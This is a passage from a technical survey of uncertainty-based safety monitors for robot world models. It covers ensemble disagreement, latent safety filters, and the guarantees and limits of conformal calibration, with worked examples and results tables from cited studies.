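| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
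| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Only the mutual information distinguishes the first row, where both models are unsure, from the second, where they confidently disagree. In the third row, the models agree that the stack will fall. If it stays up, both were wrong, and an alarm based on disagreement could not have detected the error.

Robot models often predict continuous quantities, so each member outputs a Gaussian instead of class probabilities. One measure of disagreement for Gaussians is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which replaces ordinary entropy with a variant that has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians. For two one-dimensional members with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, it equals

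−log[ ½ ( 1 + exp( −Δ²/4σ² ) ) ]

This is 0 when the means coincide and approaches log 2, or about 0.69, as they move apart. Means that differ by 2 give 0.67 if σ is 0.5 but only 0.02 if σ is 5, because the two predicted distributions overlap almost entirely when the predicted outcome is very noisy. The variance of the two means, a simpler measure, is the same in both cases.

### Evidence that disagreement rises under shift

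Several recent studies support the basic idea. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested three networks that outline brain tumours in 271 scans. Disagreement among the networks rose by about 23 percent when the researchers severely distorted the brightness of the scans and by about 31 percent when they blurred them, while a single network's confidence barely changed. However, as the corruption grew, disagreement became a worse guide to which parts of an outline were wrong.

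In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles to predict El Niño in a simulated climate. As the climate warmed and conditions moved away from the training data, ensemble disagreement reliably tracked the growth in prediction error. Aleatoric uncertainty, which reflects ambiguity in the data, became less reliable. This matters for monitors that use posterior width, because width also mostly follows ambiguity. Gögl and Yau likewise found, in a comparison with Var-JEPA, that latent width ranked ambiguity best but an ensemble was much better for avoiding errors.

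### A robot filter that uses disagreement

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used ensemble disagreement in a latent safety filter. They trained a world model on camera images, then added five or ten small networks that each predict the next latent as a Gaussian. They used the Jensen–Rényi divergence between these predictions as the uncertainty u.

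The filter treats high disagreement as a failure in its own right. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the robot has failed. The filter combines this margin with the distance between u and a threshold ε:

margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The combined margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on ordinary data.

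A warning at the moment of failure would come too late, so the filter also looks ahead. It learns a value V(z), the lowest margin that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Apart from a discount factor used in training,

V(z) = min{ margin now, highest V(next z) over all actions }

For example, suppose the margin is 0.4 now and the two possible actions lead to latents with values of 0.3 and −0.2. The current value is 0.3, because the robot can still choose the first action. If a human operator or another controller proposes the second action, the filter replaces it with the action it estimates to be safest.

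The first test used a simulated car with a forbidden zone at the top and bottom of its area. The 1,000 training drives never entered the zone, so the filter had to infer danger from unfamiliarity alone. The researchers knew the car's true dynamics, so they could calculate which states were safe. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the two recognition rates, and the last column gives the share of test drives that stayed safe with the filter in control.

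| Uncertainty score | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 93% | 95% | 0.94 | 97% |
| Variance of the members' means | 88% | 97% | 0.93 | 94% |
| Density of latent and action | 98% | 87% | 0.92 | 77% |
| Largest variance any member predicts | 78% | 88% | 0.83 | 79% |
| Density of latent alone | 99% | 56% | 0.77 | 64% |

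A filter on latent density alone had a true negative rate of 56 percent. Seo and colleagues count safe states as positives, so the filter classified 44 percent of unsafe states as safe. One sentence in their appendix instead describes the low rate as safe states wrongly flagged, but raising the disagreement threshold by 0.3 cut the true negative rate from 95 to 43 percent, which only makes sense if the negatives are unsafe states.

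They attribute this failure to how world models extrapolate. When an imagined drive leaves the training data, the model still tends to produce a familiar latent. In one example, the model imagined a car entering a danger zone absent from its training data, and in the next frame the car had jumped to a safe position outside the zone. Each predicted latent looks ordinary on its own, so a score has to evaluate the transition from a latent and an action to the next latent. Adding the action to the density estimate raised its balanced accuracy from 0.77 to 0.92, close to the 0.94 for disagreement. In actual driving, however, disagreement had an advantage of 20 percentage points.

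### From the simulated car to a robot arm

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data contained both successes and failures. These are the results over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
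| With ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| With a density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

Filtering by ensemble disagreement halved the robot's failures compared with no filter. Filtering by the variance of the means reduced failures slightly more, but the arm left 28 percent of its tasks unfinished and succeeded less often than with no filter. Seo and colleagues say this happens because the measure does not separate noise from lack of knowledge, so the filter intervenes in situations that are merely unpredictable. When they varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 52 percent without a filter, 49 percent with the filter for known failures, and 22 percent with the disagreement filter.

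Another test used a real robot arm that pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower. The arm replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82 percent of the replays with the filter for known failures and in 8 percent with the filter that used ensemble disagreement. All the sequences were dangerous, so the test does not measure how often either filter would interrupt safe play.

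The filter can usefully tolerate some novel inputs, because disagreement about what happens next can stay low when a change doesn't affect the prediction. When the researchers changed the colour of the target block, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the robot carried on. Larger visual changes pushed disagreement above the threshold even for the fallback action, and the robot stopped. A pure novelty detector might have flagged both kinds of change.

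Ensemble disagreement helps most when the training data has gaps. In a version of the car test with an obstacle in the centre, Seo and colleagues varied the number of random training drives, some of which hit the obstacle. With no random drives, the filter that used disagreement had a balanced accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.50 for the filter without it. With 50 drives the figures were 0.93 and 0.84, and with 500 or more both filters reached 0.97.

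The researchers acknowledge that the filter does not rule out failures, because its statistical assurance covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the learned value or the fallback. The filter also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing outside disturbs it. They add that a world model can also be wrong about familiar transitions, and that the separate ensemble may not accurately reflect that model's uncertainty.

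### When all members are wrong together

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested what happens when ensemble members share an error. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery patch that increased the car's speed by half. The disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the patch, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the patch and its surroundings.

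The ensemble members had all learned the old dynamics from the same data, so they confidently made the same wrong prediction. More members trained on those drives would probably have agreed too. The disagreement score also depends only on the current latent and the proposed action, so a change in the car's dynamics can affect the score only by changing one of them.

Cao and Bansal's alternative is the gap between the latent that the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next observation:

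e = ‖ z observed − z predicted ‖

If five models all predict that a car will move 5 centimetres and it moves 7.5, their disagreement is zero, but the gap between prediction and outcome is 2.5 centimetres. In the experiment, this gap rose sharply on the slippery patch. The filter uses recent gaps to set a region around the next predicted latent, adjusts the region's radius as new errors arrive, and scores the action by the lowest safety value in the region. This triggered the fallback early enough to steer around the obstacle.

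The robot can measure the gap only after acting, so the gap would give no warning if the first mistake were irreversible, such as driving off a ledge. A monitor that uses disagreement can stop an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

In their manipulation experiments, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The researchers made the world model inaccurate by changing its time step or feeding it delayed camera images. Under these shifts, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures of any method, but it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar, and the arm often stalled. The gap-based filter completed the most tasks and had far fewer failures than a filter that ignores uncertainty.

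The hardware task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws, half of them failures, in 480 runs across four filters. When the replay jerked the dustpan suddenly, the disagreement and gap-based filters both rescued many failed throws, because the violent action was unfamiliar. When the camera images were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second, the gap-based filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best filter. Disagreement stayed low in one example they examined. They suggest this happened because a stale image still looks familiar. The replays followed fixed action sequences, so the stalling seen in simulation could not recur.

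*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), a later paper by two of the original filter's designers, addresses another kind of hidden error. In one example, a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate, and whether the egg flips depends on the amount of oil on the spatula, which the cameras cannot see. An ensemble trained on many such attempts could show no disagreement, because every member predicts that both outcomes are possible. Seo and Bajcsy argue that existing latent filters may overestimate safety because they evaluate actions under the ordinary predictions. Planning for the worst plausible outcome reduced the failure rate on a real robot arm from 44 to 13 percent.

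### Long predictions drift back to familiar latents

Disagreement has another problem when a filter looks several steps ahead, because the filter feeds the world model's predictions back into the model. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) followed imagined movements for 50 steps in four simulated robot tasks. They trained five predictors on each world model's latents and compared the imagined body positions with those from a simulation of the same actions.

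From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, even as the error in the body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the world model pulls imagined movements towards well-covered regions of latent space. The ensemble members then agree because the next step from that latent is easy to predict, but the latent no longer corresponds to what the robot's body would be doing. The model also predicted higher rewards for the imagined movements than the same actions earned in the simulator.

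Part of the initial drop in disagreement may be an artefact, because the researchers chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This selection effect cannot explain why the position error kept growing while disagreement stayed low, which also happened from familiar starting states. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a related limit with five separately trained world models. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error when actions resembled those of a controller trained for the task, but only 0.03 when actions were random.

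These results suggest checking disagreement at the first imagined step, or stopping an imagined sequence as soon as disagreement becomes high. Low disagreement at step 30 is weak evidence that the sequence is reliable, because it may have passed through an unfamiliar transition and returned to a familiar latent. Seo and colleagues trained the filter for their robot arm on imagined sequences of up to 30 steps, but they reduced this risk by penalising every unfamiliar transition.

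### Does more data make disagreement useless?

Li, Lu and colleagues have a more general objection to using epistemic uncertainty as a novelty score. As ordinary data accumulate, the distribution over a model's parameters narrows, which is called posterior contraction. (They call it posterior collapse, a term also used for the unrelated problem of a latent that ignores its input.) With unlimited data, they argue, only one setting of the parameters remains plausible and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. Novel inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty must measure something other than novelty.

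A small regression model shows how far this reaches. Let y = θx + noise, with a prior variance of 1 for θ and a noise variance of 1, and suppose that all n training inputs are at x = 1. The posterior variance of θ is 1/(1 + n), so the epistemic variance of a prediction at x is

x² / (1 + n)

With 9 observations, the variance is 0.1 at the familiar input x = 1 and 10 at the novel input x = 10. With 9,999 observations, it is 0.0001 and 0.01. An alarm with a fixed threshold of 1 would flag the novel input in the first case and miss it in the second. In this model, contraction lowers both variances but doesn't change their ranking. The novel input's variance is always 100 times the familiar input's, so an alarm with a lower threshold would flag it again.

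The premise that uncertainty vanishes with more data can also be false. Suppose y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + noise and every training input has x₂ = 0. The data then contain no information about θ₂, so its variance stays at its prior value of 1, and the epistemic variance at (0, 10) stays at 100, no matter how many observations arrive.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version of this point. In one construction, a hidden coin flip fixes the label at an input that the training distribution never includes. More ordinary data never reduces the uncertainty about that label, but one observation at the missing input removes it. In another example, the epistemic uncertainty at a novel input rose slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0145, as ordinary observations increased from 2 to 32. Collecting more of the same data may therefore be the wrong response to an alarm,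 and the system may need data from a different kind of situation.

Li, Lu and colleagues support their argument with an experiment that used a distribution over the weights of one linear layer instead of a deep ensemble. They trained the layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet, and approximated the distribution with a Gaussian. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection became worse, approaching that of a single model. They plotted the highest class probability, which mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, so once the epistemic part has shrunk, the score reduces to a single model's confidence.

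### What finite ensembles do

The members of a deep ensemble are not draws from a Bayesian posterior, so contraction need not apply to them. Young works out one case exactly, for linear models with more parameters than training examples and no noise. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the trained members' predictions at x is

α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies in directions no training example covers. Training never changes the weights in those directions, so the members keep their random starting values there.

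Suppose the training inputs vary only along the first axis. With α = 0.1, the ensemble variance is 4 for the input (0, 20) and 0 for (20, 0). More training data along the first axis does not change either value, so Li, Lu and colleagues' argument does not hold for this ensemble. With α = 1, the variance for (0, 20) rises to 400. A Bayesian model with prior variance τ² would give τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble ranks inputs correctly, but an arbitrary training choice sets the scale of its variance. An alarm can still work if engineers set its threshold on the same ensemble, but they cannot reuse that threshold after changing the starting weights.

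Other ensembles do lose their disagreement even though the true uncertainty remains. Young trained eight small networks on many simulated versions of the hidden coin problem. The best prediction in each version was a probability of one half. Training successfully taught all eight networks to give this answer, so their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

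Something similar can happen with real data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied graph neural networks, which process connected data such as traffic readings from a road network. Ensemble members with different starting weights learned nearly the same function, and they still agreed under distribution shift even though their errors grew.

Whether ensemble members still disagree after training on more data thus depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the directions the data don't cover. Li, Lu and colleagues' argument is valid when the data fully determine a model's parameters, but it doesn't show that finite neural ensembles get worse with more data. An engineer can test whether they do by training ensembles on a quarter, a half and all of the data, then comparing their AUROCs on the same novel inputs.

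### Shared encoders, diversity and cost

The members of Seo and colleagues' ensemble share one frozen encoder, so their disagreement cannot reveal anything the encoder discards. In Mootz and colleagues' maze experiment, for example, adding predictors to the planner latent would not have helped locate the block. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that calibration likewise cannot recover a hazard the model cannot represent.

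A full ensemble would train a separate encoder for each member. Seo and colleagues argue that this is impractical because the encoder and predictor learn together, so each member would have to predict latents that keep changing during training, and because copying large world models takes substantial computing resources. They tested an ensemble that shares the encoder but varies the world model's own transition network. Its balanced accuracy on the car task was 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the separate predictors. Separate encoders might also discard the same detail if they train on the same images with the same objective.

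*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared fully independent ensemble members with the usual members of a learned robot simulator, which share most of their layers. The independent members were about half as overconfident when predicting 100 steps ahead, but their errors were still about 5.2 times as large as their disagreement implied. An interval that should have contained the true value 68 percent of the time did so only 15 percent of the time. Independent members also see the training data in a different order, so shared layers may account for only part of the difference.

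The same concern applies to large language models, where training even one more model from scratch can be too expensive. Slightly altered copies of one model take little compute to make, but they repeat its mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore compares answers from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters trained by different companies. These models are more diverse, but they may still share errors because the companies train them on much of the same public text.

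Each independent member of an ensemble has to be trained, stored and run separately, which multiplies the computation and memory required. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* notes that running the members in parallel saves time but does not reduce the total computation. Five language models of 9 billion parameters need about 90 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. The small predictors that Seo and colleagues added to their world model need 2 to 4 gigabytes, and the whole system responds in under a tenth of a second.

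Using few members also makes the score noisy. If members' predictions follow a Gaussian, the standard error of a variance estimated from M members is √(2/(M − 1)) times the true variance, which is 71 percent of the true variance for five members and 14 percent for a hundred. Averaging over many latent dimensions can reduce this error.

Some ensembles save resources by sharing most weights and giving each member only a few of its own. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared one such design with a full ensemble on tabular data from California. Their epistemic uncertainty was nearly identical on familiar data, but when the data shifted, it rose more in the full ensemble.

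## Conformal calibration: which error it bounds and which it does not

The fourth premise is that designers can set an alarm threshold with known error rates. Conformal calibration is the main formal method for this. It takes any uncertainty score, such as posterior width, distance or ensemble disagreement, sets a threshold from the scores of held-out examples, and bounds one error rate of the resulting alarm. It needs such a score because it doesn't measure uncertainty itself.

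### The procedure and its proof

For an alarm that flags high scores, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n ordinary inputs that played no part in training the model or choosing the score.
2. Compute their scores and sort them.
3. Choose a target false alarm rate α and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold τ, and flag a new input if its score exceeds τ.

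With 199 calibration scores and a target of 5 percent, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Suppose the new input is ordinary and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so reordering all 200 inputs would not change their joint distribution. If no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the threshold only if at least 190 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank must be between 191 and 200. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 10/200, or 5 percent.

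This proof does not depend on what the score measures, so it holds even if the scores are random numbers. A 5 percent target requires at least 19 calibration inputs, and a 0.1 percent target requires at least 999.

The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new input, and it matters when n is small. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a version without this correction, which takes a quantile of the calibration scores alone. Both versions give the same threshold with 199 scores. With seven scores and a target false alarm rate of 15 percent, the corrected version chooses the largest score, for a rate of 12.5 percent, while the uncorrected version chooses the second largest, for a rate of 25 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a paper on a failure detector for robots, uses an uncorrected quantile and so treats its error level as approximate.

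### Luck in the calibration set

The 5 percent false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. If the calibration inputs are independent and have no tied scores, the false alarm rate from any one set follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 190. Nine in ten sets give a rate between about 2.8 and 7.7 percent.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that a large share of practitioners may get invalid results because their calibration sets are unrepresentative by chance. It proposes a stricter guarantee that holds with high probability for the calibration set in use. If the engineer in the example used the 195th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 190th, the average false alarm rate would fall to 2.5 percent, and about 97 percent of calibration sets would give a rate of at most 5 percent.

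An unlucky calibration set also affects many inputs at once, because a threshold that is too low stays too low for every later input. An equivalent form of the procedure computes a p-value for each new input, which is the share of all 200 scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score. It flags inputs with p-values of 5 percent or less. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that p-values for different inputs are dependent because they share a calibration set.

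### The same guarantee for good and bad scores

The two-dimensional linear example shows that the guarantee provides little information about detection. Suppose an engineer calibrates three scores on 199 ordinary inputs with a target of 5 percent. The thresholds for KL and reconstruction error vary with the calibration set, so the table gives typical values.

| Score | Threshold | False alarm rate | Novel input (20, 0) | Novel input (0, 20) |
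|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior width | 0.5 | 0% | Never flagged | Never flagged |
| Posterior width, ties broken at random | 0.5 | 5% | Flagged 5% of the time | Flagged 5% of the time |
| KL from the prior | 1.8 | 5% | Flagged | Never flagged |
| Squared reconstruction error | 4.1 | 5% | Flagged | Flagged |

The width is 0.5 for every input, so no input can exceed the threshold. Breaking ties at random raises the false alarm rate to exactly 5 percent, but the alarm then flags each input with a 5 percent chance, whether or not it is hazardous. The KL alarm never flags (0, 20) because no input can have a lower KL.

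The guarantee holds in every row, but the rows differ in power, the share of targeted inputs that the alarm flags. Calibration on ordinary inputs does not bound the power, and more calibration data would not improve it here.

### Calibrating on hazards

An engineer who has recorded enough hazards can reverse the procedure and bound the miss rate instead, as Mootz and colleagues do for latent safety filters. For a target miss rate δ, they score n held-out hazards and set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold. By the same argument about ranks, a new hazard scores below the threshold with probability at most δ.

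Conformal calibration needs at least 1/δ − 1 hazards to bound the miss rate at δ, which is 49 hazards for 2 percent and 499 for 0.2 percent. Mootz and colleagues took one hazard from each of 598 episodes in their maze. The threshold was the 11th smallest score, because 0.02 × (598 + 1) is 11.98, which is rounded down.

Conformal calibration was used for safety warnings before latent safety filters existed. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used it to tune warning systems for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applied it to a quadcopter with only 25 unsafe trajectories, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/26, or 3.8 percent. Its method uses all 25 both to build the classifier and to calibrate it. A standard alternative,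 a random forest, had to reserve ten of them for calibration, which raised the lowest guaranteed rate to 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

Conformal calibration bounds the miss rate, so a poor score leads to more false alarms rather than more misses. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters, and another filter that uses only the ball's position and velocity, at several target miss rates. The table shows the percentage of safe actions each filter blocked.

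| What the filter reads | 0.2% target | 1% target | 2% target | 5% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball's position and velocity | 84.0 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 36.5 | 8.2 |
| Planner latent | 66.8 | 40.2 | 30.2 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
| Safety latent | 28.0 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 |

The filter in the first row has no information about the block, yet the 2 percent bound applies to it too. It meets the bound by rejecting more than half of the safe actions. In the extreme case, the posterior width is constant and every input scores 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 and the alarm flags every input.

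The bound applies to the overall miss rate for hazards like those in the calibration set. A filter can meet it and still miss many hazards of one kind, as happened in the maze. Calibrating on that kind alone would bound its miss rate, but would need enough examples of it. There is no bound for a kind of hazard that nobody has recorded. Even familiar kinds can change when the system is in use. The maze hazards came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's proposed actions for future work.

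An engineer with data on both ordinary inputs and hazards can compute a threshold from each. If the ordinary-input threshold is lower than the hazard threshold, a single alarm can meet both targets. If it is higher, the engineer needs a better score or has to relax one of the targets.

### From single frames to whole trajectories

For a camera recording 20 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 5 percent per frame means one false alarm per second on average. To allow only one per hour, an engineer would need a rate of 1 in 72,000 and therefore at least 71,999 calibration frames. These frames would also have to be exchangeable with future ones, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one sunny drive provide little more information about a rainy drive than one of them would.

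The usual solution is to calibrate on whole trajectories. The engineer reduces each drive to one number, typically its highest score, and applies the procedure to those numbers. With 19 ordinary drives and a target of 5 percent, the threshold is the highest score across all of them. A new ordinary drive then has at most a 5 percent chance of raising any false alarm. This requires the drives to be exchangeable, but not the frames within them.

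A single threshold for a whole drive has to allow for the highest score that normal driving produces, so it can be too high for the rest of the drive. *Robot-WATCHDOG* instead sets the threshold at each point in a task to the average score at that point plus a margin. The margin is based on each calibration episode's largest deviation from these averages.

### When conditions drift

Exchangeability also fails when conditions change after calibration. If the probability of any event can differ by up to 10 percentage points between calibration and use, a false alarm rate of 5 percent can rise to 15 percent.

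Weighted conformal methods correct for a known change in inputs by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble future inputs. If a quarter of the calibration frames are from night drives but half of future frames will be, each night frame gets a weight of 2 and each daytime frame a weight of 2/3. Gibbs and Candès note that this approach requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, and the ratio of new to old input probabilities to be known or very accurately estimated. These requirements rule out most novel inputs. For example, reweighting cannot account for fog if the calibration set contains no foggy frames.

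Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduce in the same paper, needs no model of the change. At each time t, the threshold is the 1 − αₜ quantile of earlier scores. Let errₜ be 1 if the new score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The method then updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where γ is a step size. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.005, each exceedance lowers the level by 0.00475, which tends to raise the threshold. Each step without one raises the level by 0.00025, so 19 quiet steps cancel one exceedance.

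After T steps, the share of exceedances satisfies

| average of errₜ − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT)

The proof first shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite and no score can exceed it, so the level stops falling. If it rises above 1, every score exceeds the threshold and the level stops rising. Adding up all the updates then shows that the gap between the average and the target is the total change in the level divided by γT. The total change is bounded because the level stays within that range.

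The guarantee requires no assumption about the data, but it is weak in other ways. With the values above and a starting level of 0.05, the bound is 191/T, which allows a deviation of 19 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.9 points after 10,000 (over eight minutes of video at 20 frames per second). *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also stresses that the guarantee holds only on average over the stream. An alarm that goes off at every twentieth step, regardless of its input, has the right long-run rate, although its rate at any given step is either 0 or 100 percent.

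Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. ACI performed well on all 12, while fixed calibration clearly failed on some, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

However, this adaptation can be dangerous for a safety alarm. If every alarm counts as an error, ACI keeps the long-run alarm rate near 5 percent whatever the inputs are. In a long series of hazards, the threshold would rise until about 95 percent of them passed without an alarm. To avoid this, the engineer could update the threshold only on inputs that someone has confirmed to be ordinary, which takes time and requires labels.

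Cao and Bansal avoid the problem by using the quantile as the radius of the region that their filter checks around each predicted latent, so larger errors make the filter more cautious. They cap the radius using trajectory-level calibration and prove a bound for the combination. With the settings of their robot-arm simulation, the bound guarantees with at least 95 percent probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius in no more than about 30 percent of the steps of a long run. This assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can break this assumption, because it triggers recovery actions that the calibration runs may not contain.

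### Conformal detectors built on VAEs

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined conformal calibration with a VAE to monitor a simulated emergency braking system. One network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and another decides how hard to brake. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the VAE on 8,160 images with little or no rain and calibrated it on 2,040 more. The detector processes each new image in five steps:

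1. Encode the image and draw N samples of z from q(z|x).
2. Decode each sample and measure its squared difference from the image.
3. Convert each difference into a p-value, the share of calibration errors that are at least as large.
4. Combine the N p-values into one number, called a martingale, that grows when many of them are small.
5. Add up the logarithm of this number over time, subtracting a constant at each step and never going below zero, and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

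The martingale multiplies factors of the form εp^(ε−1), one for each p-value p, and averages the product over values of ε between 0 and 1. With ε fixed at 0.5, a p-value of 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.71 and a p-value of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5. The product is about 0.03 after ten p-values of 0.5 and almost 10 million after ten of 0.01.

In 92 of 200 simulated drives, the rain became heavier than any in training. In one of those drives, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. With ten samples per image, the detector detected all 92 and raised no false alarms in the other 108. It took about 19 frames on average, just under a second, to react after the rain passed the training limit. At 97 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 25 metres in that time. Ten samples took 37 milliseconds to process, within the 50 milliseconds between frames, but 20 samples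 took 75.

These are good results, but the conformal guarantee does not extend to the final alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos treat the N p-values as independent, but they all come from one image and one calibration set. If an ordinary image is hard to reconstruct, the p-values will all tend to be small. In one ordinary drive, the score rose when a speed limit sign came into view, because the VAE reconstructed it poorly. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the alarm threshold by searching for settings with a short detection delay. Their false alarm rate is therefore an empirical measurement without a conformal guarantee.

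A second test used lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The detector flagged all 105 drives, but only 69 ended in a crash. It detected that the lines were novel but did not distinguish the harmful ones. Cai and Koutsoukos leave how to do that as an open question.

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the method by making the latent depend on the network's prediction as well as its input. They tested the braking system on 50 drives for each of three changes:

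| Change | Missed, plain reconstruction error | Missed, weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier rain | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| A lead vehicle of twice the usual size | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Distances of 15 to 45 metres, absent from training | 11–13 of 50 | 2–3 of 50 |

The weighted error emphasises the pixels that most influence the distance estimate. It missed fewer of the unfamiliar distances, but it raised three or four false alarms in 50 ordinary drives, while the plain error raised none.

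The score did much worse on vibration data from a gearbox. When the load on the gearbox increased, a classifier's accuracy at identifying faults fell from 99.1 to 60.5 percent. Reconstruction error separated the two loads with an AUROC of only 0.58, and distance in latent space reached 0.70. Calibrating such a score can make its false alarm rate correct, but the alarm will still miss most of the change. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* reports an AUROC of about 0.85 for detecting people as a novel class in airport images, after training on images of only aircraft and ground vehicles.

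### World models in 2026

Cai and Koutsoukos use the posterior only to draw samples, whereas Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, calibrate an alarm on latent width. Their VAE-style world model predicts a Gaussian for each number in the next latent, and they average the standard deviations. They trained it only on successful runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables under remote control. Each run's score is the highest smoothed value of that average, and they set the threshold using successful runs alone, with a target false alarm rate of 15 percent.

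| Score | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Latent width | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| Prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Density under a flow | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Random numbers | 55.3% | 25.7% |

Prediction width flagged the most failures, so this is one of the more encouraging results for the alarm that the four premises describe. The training may explain part of the difference from standard VAEs. The loss, as written in the paper, includes the entropy of the predicted Gaussian, so training directly rewards narrow predictions on successful runs. Nothing forces predictions to be wider on other runs, though they were in this test.

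The evidence is limited, however, because the evaluation used nine failed runs and seven successful ones, and most failures were dropped cables. Width also rose during grab attempts that were not failures, because such attempts are rare in the training data. The rank argument holds for random numbers too, yet the random baseline flagged about 45 percent of successful runs instead of the intended 15 percent. Ward and colleagues attribute gaps between intended and actual rates to the small number of runs.

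*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) uses conformal thresholds in one system both to classify known failures and to reject unfamiliar inputs.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, build calibration into the planner instead of adding an alarm afterwards. They calibrate three quantities:

- the error in the world model's prediction of the next latent, which gives a region around each prediction
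- the Mahalanobis distance from the calibration latents, which keeps plans in familiar territory
- the output of an obstacle classifier, whose threshold they set on images that violate the safety rule

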